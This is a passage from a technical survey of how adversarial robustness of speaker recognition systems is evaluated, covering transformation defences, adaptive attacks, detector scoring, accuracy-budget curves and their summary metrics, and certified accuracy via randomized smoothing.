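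Even the 86.7% is probably too high. The paper doesn't describe averaging the attack over random draws of the noise, and Chen and colleagues criticise it for this in their SpeakerGuard study. They found that added noise stopped protecting the system once the attack averaged over draws. Their noise was much quieter, at an SNR of 16 dB, so the effect may differ in size here. Rerunning BIM with 1, 10 and 100 draws per step would show how much of the 86.7% remains. Unlike the other defences here, noise defences sometimes permit a proof of robustness.

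### Twenty-two transformations

The SpeakerGuard study tested 22 ways of transforming a recording or its features. Seven act on the waveform by rounding, adding noise, smoothing, resampling or filtering, seven compress the audio, and eight are versions of feature compression, which randomly groups similar frames. Chen and colleagues ran seven types of attack, four using gradients and three using only the system's outputs, against a statistical system with ten enrolled speakers and 1,000 test recordings.

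They began with attacks that ignored the transformation. The table shows accuracy under PGD with ε = 0.002 for a selection.

| Transformation | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Added noise | 89.2% | 77.8% | 81.2% |
| Rounding to 512 steps | 86.8% | 61.2% | 67.2% |
| Median smoothing | 83.9% | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Feature compression | 94.0% | 16.3% | 20.8% |
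| Opus, constant bit rate | 88.6% | 17.4% | 23.3% |
| Speex, constant bit rate | 93.8% | 7.2% | 21.8% |
| AMR, constant bit rate | 96.8% | 6.4% | 15.9% |
| AAC, constant bit rate | 92.7% | 2.8% | 2.7% |
| MP3, constant bit rate | 96.4% | 0% | 0% |
| AAC, variable bit rate | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| MP3, variable bit rate | 99.6% | 0% | 0% |

For most of the transformations that helped, an attack with 100 steps did less damage than one with ten. The extra steps probably overfitted the perturbation to the undefended system, as a transfer attack can overfit to its source model. The settings may not be the best for every attack, since Chen and colleagues chose them using FGSM, the weakest one.

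They then made the attacks adaptive. They could use exact gradients for smoothing, resampling and filtering, but used the identity approximation for rounding and audio compression, and averaging for added noise and feature compression. Added noise and rounding, the two best defences in the table, lost much of their apparent protection, as did smoothing and filtering. Variable-bit-rate compression had seemed useful against the quietest Carlini-Wagner perturbations, but the adaptive version of that attack reduced accuracy with AAC from 89.7% to about 20%, while lowering the SNR by no more than about 4 dB.

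An attack designed for a particular defence is not necessarily strong. Chen and colleagues also designed an attack for feature compression, which repeats each frame several times so that the compression should give back the intended sequence. However, the compression's random grouping often returned the frames in the wrong order, and ordinary averaging worked better than the custom attack.

The three attacks that don't use gradients were less successful. Added noise and feature compression still worked against most of them, even when the attacks were adapted to the defence, probably because randomness distorts the estimates that such attacks make from repeated queries. Variable bit rates had a similar effect. An operator who hides the model may therefore get some benefit from a random defence, at least against these attacks.

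Chen and colleagues also combined six transformations with adversarial training on AudioNet, the 251-speaker network. With adversarial training alone, accuracy under 100 steps of PGD was 53.8%. Adding mean smoothing, median smoothing or resampling reduced it to about 44%, so a second defence can make a system less accurate under attack.

### Constant-bit-rate compression: robustness or a weak test?

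Against all five constant-bit-rate codecs, adaptive FGSM and PGD attacks using the identity approximation were no more effective than versions that ignored the compression. Chen and colleagues contrast this with image classification, where attacks using the same approximation had defeated every input transformation in two well-known studies.

An adaptive attacker can ignore the defence, so robustness should be judged by the lowest accuracy under either kind of attack. By that measure the codecs are not robust, because PGD that ignored them reduced accuracy to 17.4% or less at ten steps, and to zero for MP3.

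Chen and colleagues found that constant-bit-rate compression changes the waveform much more than rounding or variable-bit-rate compression does, and that its output is misaligned in time with the input. These differences also made the approximation fail, but they have little to do with how well compression protects the system. They suggest aligning the output with the input or finding a better approximation, but leave this to later work. Even with the poor gradient, the Carlini-Wagner attack often succeeded by using larger perturbations. Its SNR was 32.7 dB for AAC and 34.7 dB for MP3, compared with 53 dB on the undefended system. These perturbations were still slightly quieter than those of PGD at ε = 0.002.

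Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026) show in *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR* how much a better gradient approximation can matter. They studied speech recognition, which is measured by word error rate, but the gradient problem is the same. A neural codec replaces each short stretch of speech features with the nearest entry in a learned list, then uses further lists to encode what is left over. Choosing the nearest entry has no useful derivative, so they approximate it with a weighted blend of entries. The nearest entries get the most weight, and their share grows as the attack proceeds. They score the resulting audio on the real codec.

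When the attack used the identity approximation and ε = 0.005, three neural codecs kept the word error rate of the speech recogniser Whisper at about 7%, compared with 5.3% on clean speech without a codec. But PGD that ignored the codecs had produced error rates of 9% to 11% with a fifth of the budget. Prescott and colleagues found that the loss barely rose during the identity-approximation attack. The blended approximation raised it much more, caused far more errors at strong and medium compression, and largely removed the apparent advantage of medium compression. They did not tune the blended approximation for each codec, so stronger attacks may exist.

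For the older codecs in the speaker identification study, a weak test is the more likely explanation. How far accuracy would fall is unknown until someone tries a good approximation, but the existing results are already poor.

### The price in clean accuracy

Preprocessing also reduces accuracy on clean speech. In the SpeakerGuard tests, median smoothing lowered it by 15.9 points, rounding by 13.0 and Opus by 11.2. Variable-bit-rate AAC and MP3 barely lowered it, but they left so much of the perturbation intact that accuracy under PGD was zero.

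Retraining the recogniser on processed speech can reduce the loss of clean accuracy that a defence causes. In Joshi and colleagues' experiments with noise of standard deviation 0.2, clean accuracy was 87.3% without retraining, 97.0% after retraining the network's last layers, and 98.0% after retraining all of it. They also tried a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses the spectrogram and reconstructs it. It reduced clean accuracy to about 91%, and retraining the recogniser raised it to about 99%. Anyone comparing defences should therefore report whether the recogniser was trained for each one.

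Researchers should report the clean accuracy of both the defended and the undefended system. The difference between them is the price that every customer pays, whether or not anyone attacks. Take noise followed by the vocoder, with 95.8% clean accuracy and 86.7% under BIM at ε = 0.01, against 100% and 0% for the bare network. If a share $p$ of recordings are attacks of this kind, the two systems are equally accurate when

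$$100(1-p) = 95.8(1-p) + 86.7p,$$

which gives $p \approx 4.6\%$. If one recording in a thousand is an attack, the defence raises the overall error rate from 0.1% to about 4.2%. It may still be worthwhile, because letting in an impostor can cost a bank far more than asking a customer to repeat a sentence. But the bank needs both clean figures to decide.

*A Study of the Removability of Speaker-Adversarial Perturbations* gives a more recent comparison of *purification*, the attempt to remove a perturbation before recognition. The table shows the EER of an ECAPA-TDNN verification system on recordings of men. One attack used gradients with momentum, and the other used a network trained to generate perturbations. Both were designed with access to the recogniser but without taking the purification into account.

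| Purification | Gradient attack | Generator network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7% | 18.6% |
| Added noise | 13.0% | 4.9% |
| Vocoder | 13.7% | 8.7% |
| Rounding | 18.5% | 3.9% |
| AAC | 21.6% | 12.6% |
| Median smoothing | 38.7% | 18.1% |
| Denoiser trained on ordinary noise | 56.6% | 18.1% |
| Denoiser trained on attacked speech | 30.7% | 1.3% |

The EER on clean, unprocessed speech was 1.2%. The comparison doesn't include clean speech after purification, so the noise itself may have caused some of the 13.0% EER for added noise. The last row shows that a defender can also benefit from knowing the attack. But the 1.3% may overstate how well the denoiser works, because the researchers trained the generator together with a network that removes its perturbations, which probably made them easier to remove.

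These tests are weak for an operator, because an attacker could adapt to any of the methods. They are more informative about privacy, because a snooper can try every purification method on an altered recording after it is published, when the person who published it can no longer change it.

### Scoring a detector

A detector rejects recordings that seem to contain a perturbation. Rejecting clean speech is an error, so clean accuracy should count only the recordings that the system both accepts and names correctly. In an invented test with 1,000 clean and 1,000 attacked recordings, the results might be:

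| Recordings | Right name | Wrong name | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 940 | 10 | 50 |
| Attacked | 50 | 150 | 800 |

Clean accuracy is 94.0%. Leaving out the rejections would inflate it to 98.9%. For the attack, researchers could report 80% detection, 25% accuracy among accepted recordings, or 5% accuracy among all recordings. An attacker who wants the system to return any wrong name succeeds 15% of the time, while one who wants to lock a customer out succeeds 95% of the time. Reporting all six counts (correct, wrong and rejected, for both clean and attacked recordings) lets the reader calculate whichever figure matters.

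*Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* tests a detector trained only on genuine speech. The detector maps recordings to points in a feature space, learns a small sphere that contains most of the genuine ones, and classifies anything outside it as an attack. On a collection of 628,000 attacked samples, its EER was 11.2%. The area under its curve of detections against false alarms was 0.95, so a random attacked recording scored as more suspicious than a random genuine one 95% of the time.

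These figures make the detector seem more useful than it would be in practice. Suppose 100 of 100,000 recordings are attacks. At the EER threshold, the detector would catch about 89 of them and reject about 11,200 genuine recordings. An operator would want a stricter limit on false rejections, such as 1%. If the scores of both groups followed normal distributions with equal spread, the detector would miss nearly half of the attacks at that limit. The evaluator should therefore report the detection rate at such a limit, with the threshold fixed in advance, as for verification.

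The clean speech must also match the attacked speech in everything except the perturbation. About 93% of the samples in this collection have passed through a loudspeaker and a microphone. Unless the clean speech has too, a detector could score well by recognising the loudspeaker.

The threat model in this study includes attackers who know the verification model, but none who know the detector. An adaptive attacker would add the detector's score to the loss and search for a perturbation that defeats both. Testing the two separately doesn't show how often an attack defeats both. If 90% of attacked recordings fool the verification model and 50% get past the detector, the share that do both could be anywhere from 40% to 50%, and an attack that targets both could raise it further.

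## Accuracy across budgets: curves, areas and single-number scores

An *accuracy-budget curve* plots a system's adversarial accuracy against the perturbation budget ε. It starts at the clean accuracy, where ε is zero, and falls as the attacker is allowed to change the recording more. Two systems' curves can cross, so which system is more accurate can depend on the budget. Researchers have proposed many ways to condense a curve, or a table of attack results, into one number, and these methods can rank the same systems differently.

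### Drawing the curve

For an attack with a fixed budget, such as FGSM or BIM, the simplest method is to run it at several budgets and join the points. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, avoid the gaps between points by searching for each input's smallest successful budget. Suppose BIM causes an error on a recording at ε = 0.1. The researcher next tries 0.05, then 0.025 if that works or 0.075 if it doesn't, and keeps halving the range in this way. After ten halvings, the range is about 0.0001 wide.

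The search assumes that an attack that works at one budget also works at every larger one. FGSM often breaks this assumption because it can overshoot. If FGSM works at 0.001 but fails at 0.05, the search will continue only above 0.05 and return too large a distance.

A minimum-distance attack such as Carlini-Wagner gives the whole curve of accuracy against budget in one run. For a transfer attack, the researcher computes perturbations on the source model at each budget and scores the perturbed files on the target model, because the smallest perturbation that works on the source may be too weak to work on the target.

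Dong and colleagues also plot accuracy against the number of attack steps or queries. By that measure, a system that falls to 0% after 100 steps is more resistant than one that falls to 0% after 10. The difference matters to an operator who can limit queries, but both systems have a robust accuracy of zero.

Accuracy should never rise as the attack budget grows, and it should eventually reach zero, so a curve makes some failed attacks easy to spot. Carlini and colleagues recommend extending the budget axis until the attack succeeds on every input. For audio, one can estimate roughly the budget at which accuracy must have fallen to chance or below. A budget equal to a recording's peak lets the attacker turn it into silence, which leaves no voice to identify, so accuracy can't be better than guessing. With twice that budget, the attacker can substitute another person's speech of the same peak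 level.

The FGSM curve that Joshi and colleagues measured for their undefended network with noise-trained last layers fails both checks. Accuracy rises with the budget and is still 91.1% at ε = 0.2, while the same network's accuracy under BIM is 0% from ε = 0.01 onwards.

### The case against a single budget

In *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) looked at 22 papers on robustness from three machine learning conferences. Twelve gave results for only one budget, and only five examined a wide range. Risse and colleagues then tested published image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The table shows the classifiers' accuracies under PGD, converted from error rates. Budgets are fractions of the range of pixel values.

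| Training method | ε = 1/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Adversarial training with wide margins | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Loss that bounds the worst case | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Wide margins for several norms | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Adversarial training ranks first at the smallest budget, third at the middle one and last at the largest. All three budgets are within the range researchers commonly use for these images, so a paper could have reported any of the three rankings.

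Risse and colleagues also prove that two curves can cross any number of times. For any two finite lists of budgets with none in common, there exist a dataset and two classifiers such that the first classifier is more robust at every budget on one list and the second is more robust at every budget on the other.

Suppose, for example, that the smallest successful perturbations for four recordings are 1, 4, 5 and 8 thousandths on system A, and 2, 3, 6 and 7 thousandths on system B.

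| Budget ε | 0.0015 | 0.0035 | 0.0055 | 0.0075 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of A | 75% | 75% | 25% | 25% |
| Accuracy of B | 100% | 50% | 50% | 0% |

The more accurate system switches at every budget in the table. Both systems have a mean and median distance of 0.0045, so neither summary distinguishes them.

Testing at a single budget also encourages defences that work only up to that budget. On two image datasets, Risse and colleagues found that the slope of the accuracy curve changed at about the budget used in training. They suggest that the training may have moved the decision boundaries just beyond the tested distance. Plotting accuracy across a range of budgets makes this visible.

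In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues found the same instability in a much larger comparison. Of 20 CIFAR-10 classifiers, 17 moved at least five places in the ranking as the L2 budget varied, and all ten ImageNet classifiers moved at least two places as the L-infinity budget varied. The CIFAR-10 classifier with the best overall score under L-infinity was in the bottom half under each of the other three norms they tested.

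### Two speaker networks whose curves cross

Joshi and colleagues trained two versions of the same speaker network on recordings altered by PGD, one with a budget of 0.001 and the other with 0.01. These are their accuracies under BIM:

| Budget ε | 0 (clean) | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained at 0.001 | 97.2% | 96.7% | 90.3% | 19.8% | 1.6% |
| Trained at 0.01 | 70.9% | 71.1% | 66.9% | 39.2% | 8.3% |

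The network trained at 0.001 leads by 23 points at ε = 0.001 and trails by 19 at ε = 0.01. An obvious way to settle which is better overall is to compare the *normalised area* under each curve, which is the average accuracy over the range of budgets:

$$\bar A = \frac{1}{\varepsilon_{\max}} \int_0^{\varepsilon_{\max}} A(\varepsilon)\, d\varepsilon.$$

With only a few measured budgets, the trapezoid rule estimates the integral by drawing a straight line between neighbouring points. It multiplies the average of the two accuracies by the distance between the budgets. For the network trained at 0.001, this gives

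$$\frac{96.95 \times 0.0001 + 93.5 \times 0.0009 + 55.05 \times 0.009 + 10.7 \times 0.09}{0.1} = 15.5\%.$$

The result for the other network is 26.8%, so it appears to be the more robust one. But the order depends on the axis:

| Horizontal axis | Trained at 0.001 | Trained at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, 0 to 0.1 | 15.5% | 26.8% |
| Linear, 0 to 0.01 | 58.9% | 54.7% |
| Logarithmic, 0.0001 to 0.1 | 53.1% | 48.6% |

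On the linear axis from 0 to 0.1, budgets between 0.01 and 0.1 take up 90% of the width, and the network trained at 0.01 is more accurate there. A logarithmic axis gives each tenfold increase in budget the same width, so small budgets count much more.

Even these comparisons rest on very few measurements. Nobody measured accuracy between 0.01 and 0.1, yet that interval accounts for 62% of the first network's area on the longer linear axis and 80% of the second's. Because the true accuracy curve can't rise as the budget grows, the measured points limit the area to between 4.1% and 26.9% for the first network and between 11.7% and 42.0% for the second. These ranges overlap, so the data don't establish which area is larger.

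The result for the linear axis ending at 0.01 is especially fragile. If accuracy falls linearly with the logarithm of the budget instead of the budget itself, the areas become 47.6% and 50.2% and the ranking reverses. The data firmly show only that the BIM curves cross somewhere between 0.001 and 0.01, a range that includes the usual budget of 0.002. Running BIM at 0.002, 0.003 and 0.005 would locate the crossing much more precisely and would take little compute compared with training the networks.

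The accuracies on the curve may also be too high. Joshi and colleagues probably ran BIM for only seven steps, and the second network still had 8.0% accuracy at ε = 0.2. A stronger attack would probably lower this end of the curve, which strongly affects the area under it.

Dividing the area by clean accuracy measures how much of its performance a system retains. On the linear axis ending at 0.01, this raises the first network's score from 58.9% to 61% and the second's from 54.7% to 77%. The second network now scores much higher than the first, mainly because its clean accuracy was lower. The relative drop distorts comparisons in the same way at a single budget.

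### What an area measures

The area under a complete curve has a simple meaning. If $d_i$ is the smallest successful perturbation for recording $i$, with $d_i = 0$ for clean errors, then that recording adds to the accuracy at every budget below $d_i$ and at none above it. Its contribution to the area is therefore $d_i$ itself, and

$$\int_0^\infty A(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i.$$

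The area under the curve is the mean distance. If the axis stops at $\varepsilon_{\max}$, any larger distance counts as $\varepsilon_{\max}$. On a logarithmic axis, the area corresponds to the mean log distance, with distances outside the axis range moved to the nearest end.

A few very robust recordings can therefore dominate a linear area. Suppose five recordings have distances of 0, 0.001, 0.002, 0.004 and 0.05. The mean is 0.0114, and the last recording accounts for 88% of it. Doubling that recording's distance would nearly double the mean without changing the accuracy at any budget below 0.05.

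Scionis and colleagues use areas to compare both attacks and defences. They combine all their attacks into a single curve, which they call the *attack frontier*. They score each attack by how close its own curve comes to the frontier.

They used these scores to decide how to divide a fixed amount of computation among the attacks. Their method starts with no attacks and repeatedly adds the run that improves the score most per unit of computation. They chose the combinations using 17 classifiers and tested them on 13 others. With 12,000 passes through the network per image, the combination came at least as close to the frontier as AutoAttack on 12 of the 13 classifiers for L2 and 10 for L-infinity. The score is relative to the pool, so an attack could reach 100% and still miss perturbations that every attack in the pool misses.

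For defences, they take the largest distance for each image across all the classifiers compared. The curve for these distances is the *defence frontier*, and a classifier's *Defense Optimality Index* (DOI) is its area divided by the frontier's area. Systems A and B in the four-recording example would both have a DOI of 90%.

As Scionis and colleagues note, ranking by the DOI doesn't require choosing a reference ε. It doesn't require choosing an endpoint for the axis either. But because the DOI covers the complete curve, it gives the same ranking as mean distance, so it still gives equal weight to equal steps on a linear axis.

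At the standard L-infinity budget for ImageNet, two classifiers were 54.1% and 54.0% accurate, but their DOIs were 75.0% and 83.9%. The first, which ranked only fourth by DOI, must have had accuracy that fell faster than the second's at larger budgets or was lower at smaller ones. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that the area doesn't show which, and advise choosing between defences according to the budgets at which robustness matters most.

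They also describe a way to save computation with curves. Suppose someone has tested an established system A with 12,000 passes and a new system B with 4,000. More attacks can only lower B's curve, so if it is already below A's everywhere, they can reject B without running the other 8,000 passes. This is sensible for choosing a system, but it doesn't prove that A is more robust, since A's curve is also only an upper bound and a new attack might lower it further.

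### Medians and minimum requirements

The *median minimum distance* is the budget at which accuracy falls to 50%, provided that recordings misidentified without an attack are given a distance of zero. Unlike the mean, it isn't affected by how far the most robust recordings are from an error, but it also doesn't measure how close the most vulnerable ones are. A system that misidentifies 40% of its recordings under tiny perturbations can have the same median as one that makes no errors until the budget is just below the median.

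For the two speaker networks, the median lies between 0.001 and 0.01, where accuracy was not measured. Linear interpolation on a logarithmic axis gives a median of 0.0037 for the network trained at 0.001 and 0.0041 for the network trained at 0.01. On a linear axis, the medians are 0.0061 and 0.0065. The network trained at 0.01 has the higher median either way, but its lead of about 0.0004 is much smaller than the difference of about 0.0024 between the two interpolation methods.

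Leaving out recordings that the system got wrong without an attack more than triples the median distance for the network trained at 0.01, to between 0.013 and 0.021, but barely changes the other network's. Any report of a median distance should therefore state whether it includes these recordings.

An operator may find it more useful to know the *largest budget that keeps a required accuracy*. The network trained at 0.001 meets a 90% requirement up to a budget of about 0.001, while the network trained at 0.01 never meets it. At ε = 0.01, only the latter of the two meets a 35% requirement. Sampling error can change the result when accuracy is close to the requirement. An accuracy of 90.3% on 1,283 recordings has a 95% interval from 88.6% to 91.8%, so the true accuracy of the network trained at 0.001 may be below 90% even at a budget of 0.001.

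*Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance* (McCoppin, Dawson and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool called ROBY that takes the largest budget at which a system keeps the required accuracy and divides it by the largest plausible budget. If a system keeps the required accuracy up to 0.002 and the largest plausible budget is 0.01, its score is 20%. Scores are comparable across studies only if every study uses the same largest plausible budget.

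Their own measure, *expected viable performance* (EVP), combines a required accuracy τ with an area:

$$\mathrm{EVP}(\tau) = \int_0^{D_\tau} A(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon,$$

where $D_\tau$ is the budget at which accuracy first drops below τ. The reasoning is that nobody would use a system below the required accuracy, so differences there shouldn't count. This also removes the need to choose where the axis ends. The following table applies EVP to the two speaker networks, with straight lines between the measured points on a linear axis. The values are in thousandths.

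| Required accuracy τ | Trained at 0.001 | Trained at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.1 | 0 |
| 50% | 4.5 | 3.9 |
| 30% | 5.6 | 14.7 |

McCoppin and colleagues found similar reversals among four CIFAR-10 networks. When they required more than about 95% accuracy, the network without adversarial training had the highest EVP. When they required between 85% and 95%, a network trained on small perturbations scored highest, and at lower requirements, training on larger perturbations gave the highest score.

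They say that τ should come from the costs and benefits of the application, but they also offer a default for when these are unknown. With $C$ classes, it is

$$\tau = \frac{1}{C} + 0.5\sqrt{\frac{1}{C}\left(1-\frac{1}{C}\right)}.$$

This gives a default threshold of 10% for 40 speakers and 3.5% for 251. Both are better than guessing, but no bank would consider a system viable if it misidentified nine customers in ten. The default is therefore too low to be useful for speaker identification.

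The sharp cutoff also makes the score sensitive to small changes in accuracy. With τ = 70%, the network trained at 0.01 has an EVP above zero because its clean accuracy is 70.9%. If it had misidentified 12 more of the 1,283 clean recordings, its EVP would have been zero. McCoppin and colleagues mention softer thresholds as future work, which would reduce this sensitivity.

### Worst case and average over attacks

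Researchers also often combine results from different attacks. Carlini and colleagues recommend the *per-recording worst case*, which counts a recording as correct only if the system identifies the speaker under every attack. Mousavi and colleagues use this measure in their four-attack test.

A published table of accuracies usually gives only a range for worst-case accuracy, the share of recordings a system identifies correctly under every attack. If a system is 60% accurate under one attack and 55% under another, its worst-case accuracy can be anywhere from 15% to 55%, depending on how much the two sets of errors overlap. Calculating the exact figure requires the results for each recording.

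Using the worst case for each recording also avoids the inconclusive finding that system A is better against one attack and system B against another. Both systems must face the same threat model and an equally thorough set of attacks. Adding an attack can lower the worst-case accuracy but never raise it, so a system tested with ten attacks may look worse than one tested with two only because it faced more attacks.

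Averaging over attacks is much less informative. Joshi and colleagues report in their abstract that their best defence averages 93% accuracy and the undefended system 52%. The 52% matches the mean of twelve results for their ordinary ThinResNet34: five budgets each for FGSM and BIM, one Carlini-Wagner attack, and the universal perturbations, which had no effect. None of the twelve accuracies is close to 52%, since seven are between 74% and 100% and five are between 0% and 2.2%. At ε = 0.01 and above, BIM made the system misidentify every recording.

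The mean depends heavily on which tests the researcher includes. Adding three more BIM results at large budgets, all presumably 0%, would lower it from 52% to 42%. Adding three more universal perturbations that don't work would raise it to 62%. The average for the best defence is also weak evidence because the attacks only approximated the gradient of the vocoder. With the exact gradient, the average over the same twelve conditions is 76%, and accuracy under BIM at ε = 0.2 is 3.1%.

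A mean can rank an undefended network above a defended one. The next table compares the two PGD-trained networks with the undefended network from the same set of results. For the "lowest at each budget" column, I take the lower of the FGSM and BIM accuracies at each of the five budgets and average the five results.

| Network | Clean | Mean of 12 results | Lowest at each budget, averaged | R1 from the mean of 12 |
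|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 100.0% | 54.2% | 17.1% | 70.3% |
| PGD training at 0.001 | 97.2% | 53.5% | 42.0% | 69.0% |
| PGD training at 0.01 | 70.9% | 45.9% | 38.6% | 55.7% |

The undefended network has the highest mean accuracy of the three over the twelve results, even though BIM at ε = 0.001 reduces its accuracy to 2.3%, compared with 90.3% for the network trained at that budget. FGSM with large budgets raises the undefended network's mean, since it scores above 90% there, but only because the attack overshoots. Using the lower of the FGSM and BIM accuracies at each budget excludes these failed attacks and ranks the undefended network last by a wide margin.

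The last column contains the *R1 score*, the harmonic mean of clean accuracy $A_c$ and accuracy under attack $A_a$:

$$R_1 = \frac{2A_cA_a}{A_c+A_a}.$$

A harmonic mean is closer to the smaller of its two inputs, which is useful for a score that has to balance clean and adversarial accuracy. A system with 100% clean accuracy and 0% adversarial accuracy has an R1 of zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 50%.

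But R1 loses this property if $A_a$ is already an average over attacks. The undefended network's accuracy is zero under some attacks, but its average is 54.2%, which gives it the highest R1 in the table, 70.3%. If $A_a$ is instead the average of the lowest accuracies, R1 is 29% for the undefended network, 59% for the one trained at 0.001 and 50% for the one trained at 0.01.

### A score that needs no attack

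Pu, Song and Wang (2025), in *NCCR*, propose the neuron cover change rate (NCCR), which measures how much small random noise in the input changes the outputs of a network's neurons. A lower score is supposed to mean a more robust network. The score requires no adversarial recordings, and it is quick to compute because it uses only forward passes through the network and no gradients.

Tests of this idea used handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, with one ordinarily trained network and two networks trained with PGD-based methods for each dataset. Under PGD attack, the ordinary networks had 0% accuracy, while the others had about 94% on digits and 47% on CIFAR-10. The ordinary networks also had the highest NCCRs.

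This is weak evidence for a general measure of robustness. Telling an ordinary network from an adversarially trained one is an easy test, and the two adversarially trained networks had nearly the same accuracy on each dataset. Accuracy under random noise can also reveal little about accuracy under attack. In Pu and colleagues' own results, the ordinary CIFAR-10 network was still 93.5% accurate with the noise but 0% accurate under PGD.

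In speaker identification, the network that Joshi and colleagues fully retrained with random noise is a similar case. It was 98.0% accurate on noisy recordings, but BIM at ε = 0.01 reduced its accuracy to 0.5% when no noise was added at test time. NCCR is based on neurons rather than final answers, so it might still flag this network, but nobody has reported that test.

NCCR can also differ between two networks that behave identically, unless it compares each neuron's change with that neuron's usual output. In many networks, multiplying a layer's outputs by ten and dividing the next layer's weights by ten changes no answers, but the neurons in that layer then change ten times as much under noise.

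For speaker recognition, Pu and colleagues used NCCR only to detect attacked recordings, not to compare the robustness of systems. On 2,887 test recordings from 251 LibriSpeech speakers, the area under the detection curve was between 0.94 and 0.997. Even if NCCR ranked systems well, it would not be an accuracy or a bound on one, so it could not replace a test with attacks.

### When the attacker's budget is unknown

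The best argument for areas and averages is that an operator rarely knows how large a perturbation the attacker can use. A result at ε = 0.002 is of limited help if the real limit might be 0.0005 or 0.01. McCoppin and colleagues make the argument precise by defining robustness as an expected value,

$$R = \int A(\varepsilon)\,p(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon,$$

where $p(\varepsilon)$ is the probability density of the budget. EVP is a version of this in which accuracy below the required level counts as zero.

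Computing any area therefore means assuming some distribution of budgets, whether or not the researcher states it. A linear axis from 0 to 0.1 treats all budgets in that range as equally likely, so 98% of the weight falls on budgets above 0.002 and half on those above 0.05. At 0.05, an FGSM perturbation is almost as loud as typical speech, so this is a strange assumption about an attacker who wants to go unnoticed. A logarithmic axis from 0.0001 to 0.1 puts 57% of the weight on budgets above 0.002, which seems more reasonable, but the weighting still depends on where the axis begins and ends.

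An attacker will normally use the largest budget they can without being detected, so the distribution over budgets has to represent the operator's uncertainty about that limit. The limit might depend on whether a person listens to the recordings or a detector checks them.

Stating the weights directly makes the choice easier to discuss. Suppose the operator thinks the limit is either 0.001 or 0.01, with probability $p$ for the larger one. The two PGD-trained networks are then equally accurate under BIM when

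$$90.3(1-p) + 19.8p = 66.9(1-p) + 39.2p,$$

which gives $p \approx 55\%$. The operator should prefer the network trained at 0.01 only if the larger limit is more likely than that, and even then only if they expect nearly every recording to be an attack. On clean recordings, that network is 26 points less accurate.

Averaging over attacks is harder to defend than averaging over budgets. The mean of Joshi and colleagues' twelve results assumes an attacker who picks an attack from the list at random, with a 5 in 12 chance of FGSM and a 1 in 12 chance of universal perturbations, which never work. An attacker who can run BIM has no reason to pick at random. Uncertainty about the budget can justify an average over budgets, but the accuracy used at each budget should be the lowest that any combination of the available attacks achieves.

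## Certified accuracy

Certified accuracy gives a lower bound on robust accuracy, which no attack can provide. The main way to get this bound for large networks is *randomized smoothing*, which takes a network's most common prediction under random noise and proves that no perturbation up to a certain size can change it.

### A vote among noisy copies

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the guarantee in its usual form, for image classifiers. The method replaces the original system $f$ with a smoothed system $g$, whose answer is the name that $f$ gives most often when the recording has random noise added. To certify one recording:

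1. Make about 100 copies, add fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every sample of each, and note the most frequent name, A.
2. Make $N$ more noisy copies, often 10,000 or 100,000, and count how many $f$ assigns to A.
3. From that count, compute a lower confidence bound $p_A$ on the probability that $f$ answers A.
4. If $p_A$ is above one half, return A and the *certified radius*

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A).$$

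Otherwise, the procedure abstains. $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, so it maps a probability of 50% to 0, 84% to about 1 and 97.7% to about 2. The first step uses separate copies because choosing the winner and estimating its share from the same votes would bias the estimate upwards.

Suppose σ = 0.01 and $f$ answers A for 9,900 of 10,000 copies. With 99.9% confidence, the true share of A answers is at least about 98.7%, so $R$ is about 2.2 × 0.01 = 0.022. No perturbation with an L2 norm below 0.022 can change $g$'s answer.

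The proof asks how badly the vote could go if a perturbation δ shifted the whole cloud of noisy copies. Among all networks that would produce the observed vote, the worst has a flat boundary at right angles to δ. Even that network still answers A with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right).$$

In the example, this is about 89% for a perturbation of norm 0.01, and it falls to 50% at 0.022. The argument doesn't depend on the network's design, so it works for networks of any size. But it must also cover the worst possible network, so the real one may resist much larger perturbations.

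The number of copies limits the radius. If all $N$ copies get the same name, the lower bound on the probability of that name is $\alpha^{1/N}$, where α is the accepted risk of error. With α = 0.001, the radius can't exceed 3.2σ for 10,000 copies or 3.8σ for 100,000. Reaching 4σ takes about 218,000 copies. Raising σ increases the limit much faster than adding copies does, but at some point the noise makes the voice unrecognizable. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained their networks on noisy images.

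Naming a speaker takes far fewer copies than certifying the answer, but the system must abstain when the vote is too close. Cohen and colleagues tested the same method on ImageNet photographs and found that it abstained 12% of the time with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000. An attacker with a perturbation slightly smaller than $R$ may be able to bring the vote close to even and force the system to abstain, which could lock a customer out even though the guarantee rules out a wrong name.

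### The certified-accuracy curve

Certified accuracy at radius $r$ is the share of test recordings that the smoothed system names correctly with a certified radius of at least $r$:

$$C(r) = \frac{1}{n}\,\#\{\,i : g(x_i) = y_i \ \text{and}\ R_i \ge r\,\}.$$

In an invented example with five recordings, the system identifies the speaker correctly in three, with radii of 0.031, 0.024 and 0.012. It names the wrong speaker in the fourth, with a radius of 0.028, and abstains on the fifth. The wrong answer never counts, despite its large radius, so certified accuracy is 60% at radius 0.01, 40% at 0.02 and 20% at 0.03.

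The curve falls gradually as $r$ grows, then drops sharply to zero at the maximum $r$ set by the number of copies. This drop doesn't mean that attacks start working there.

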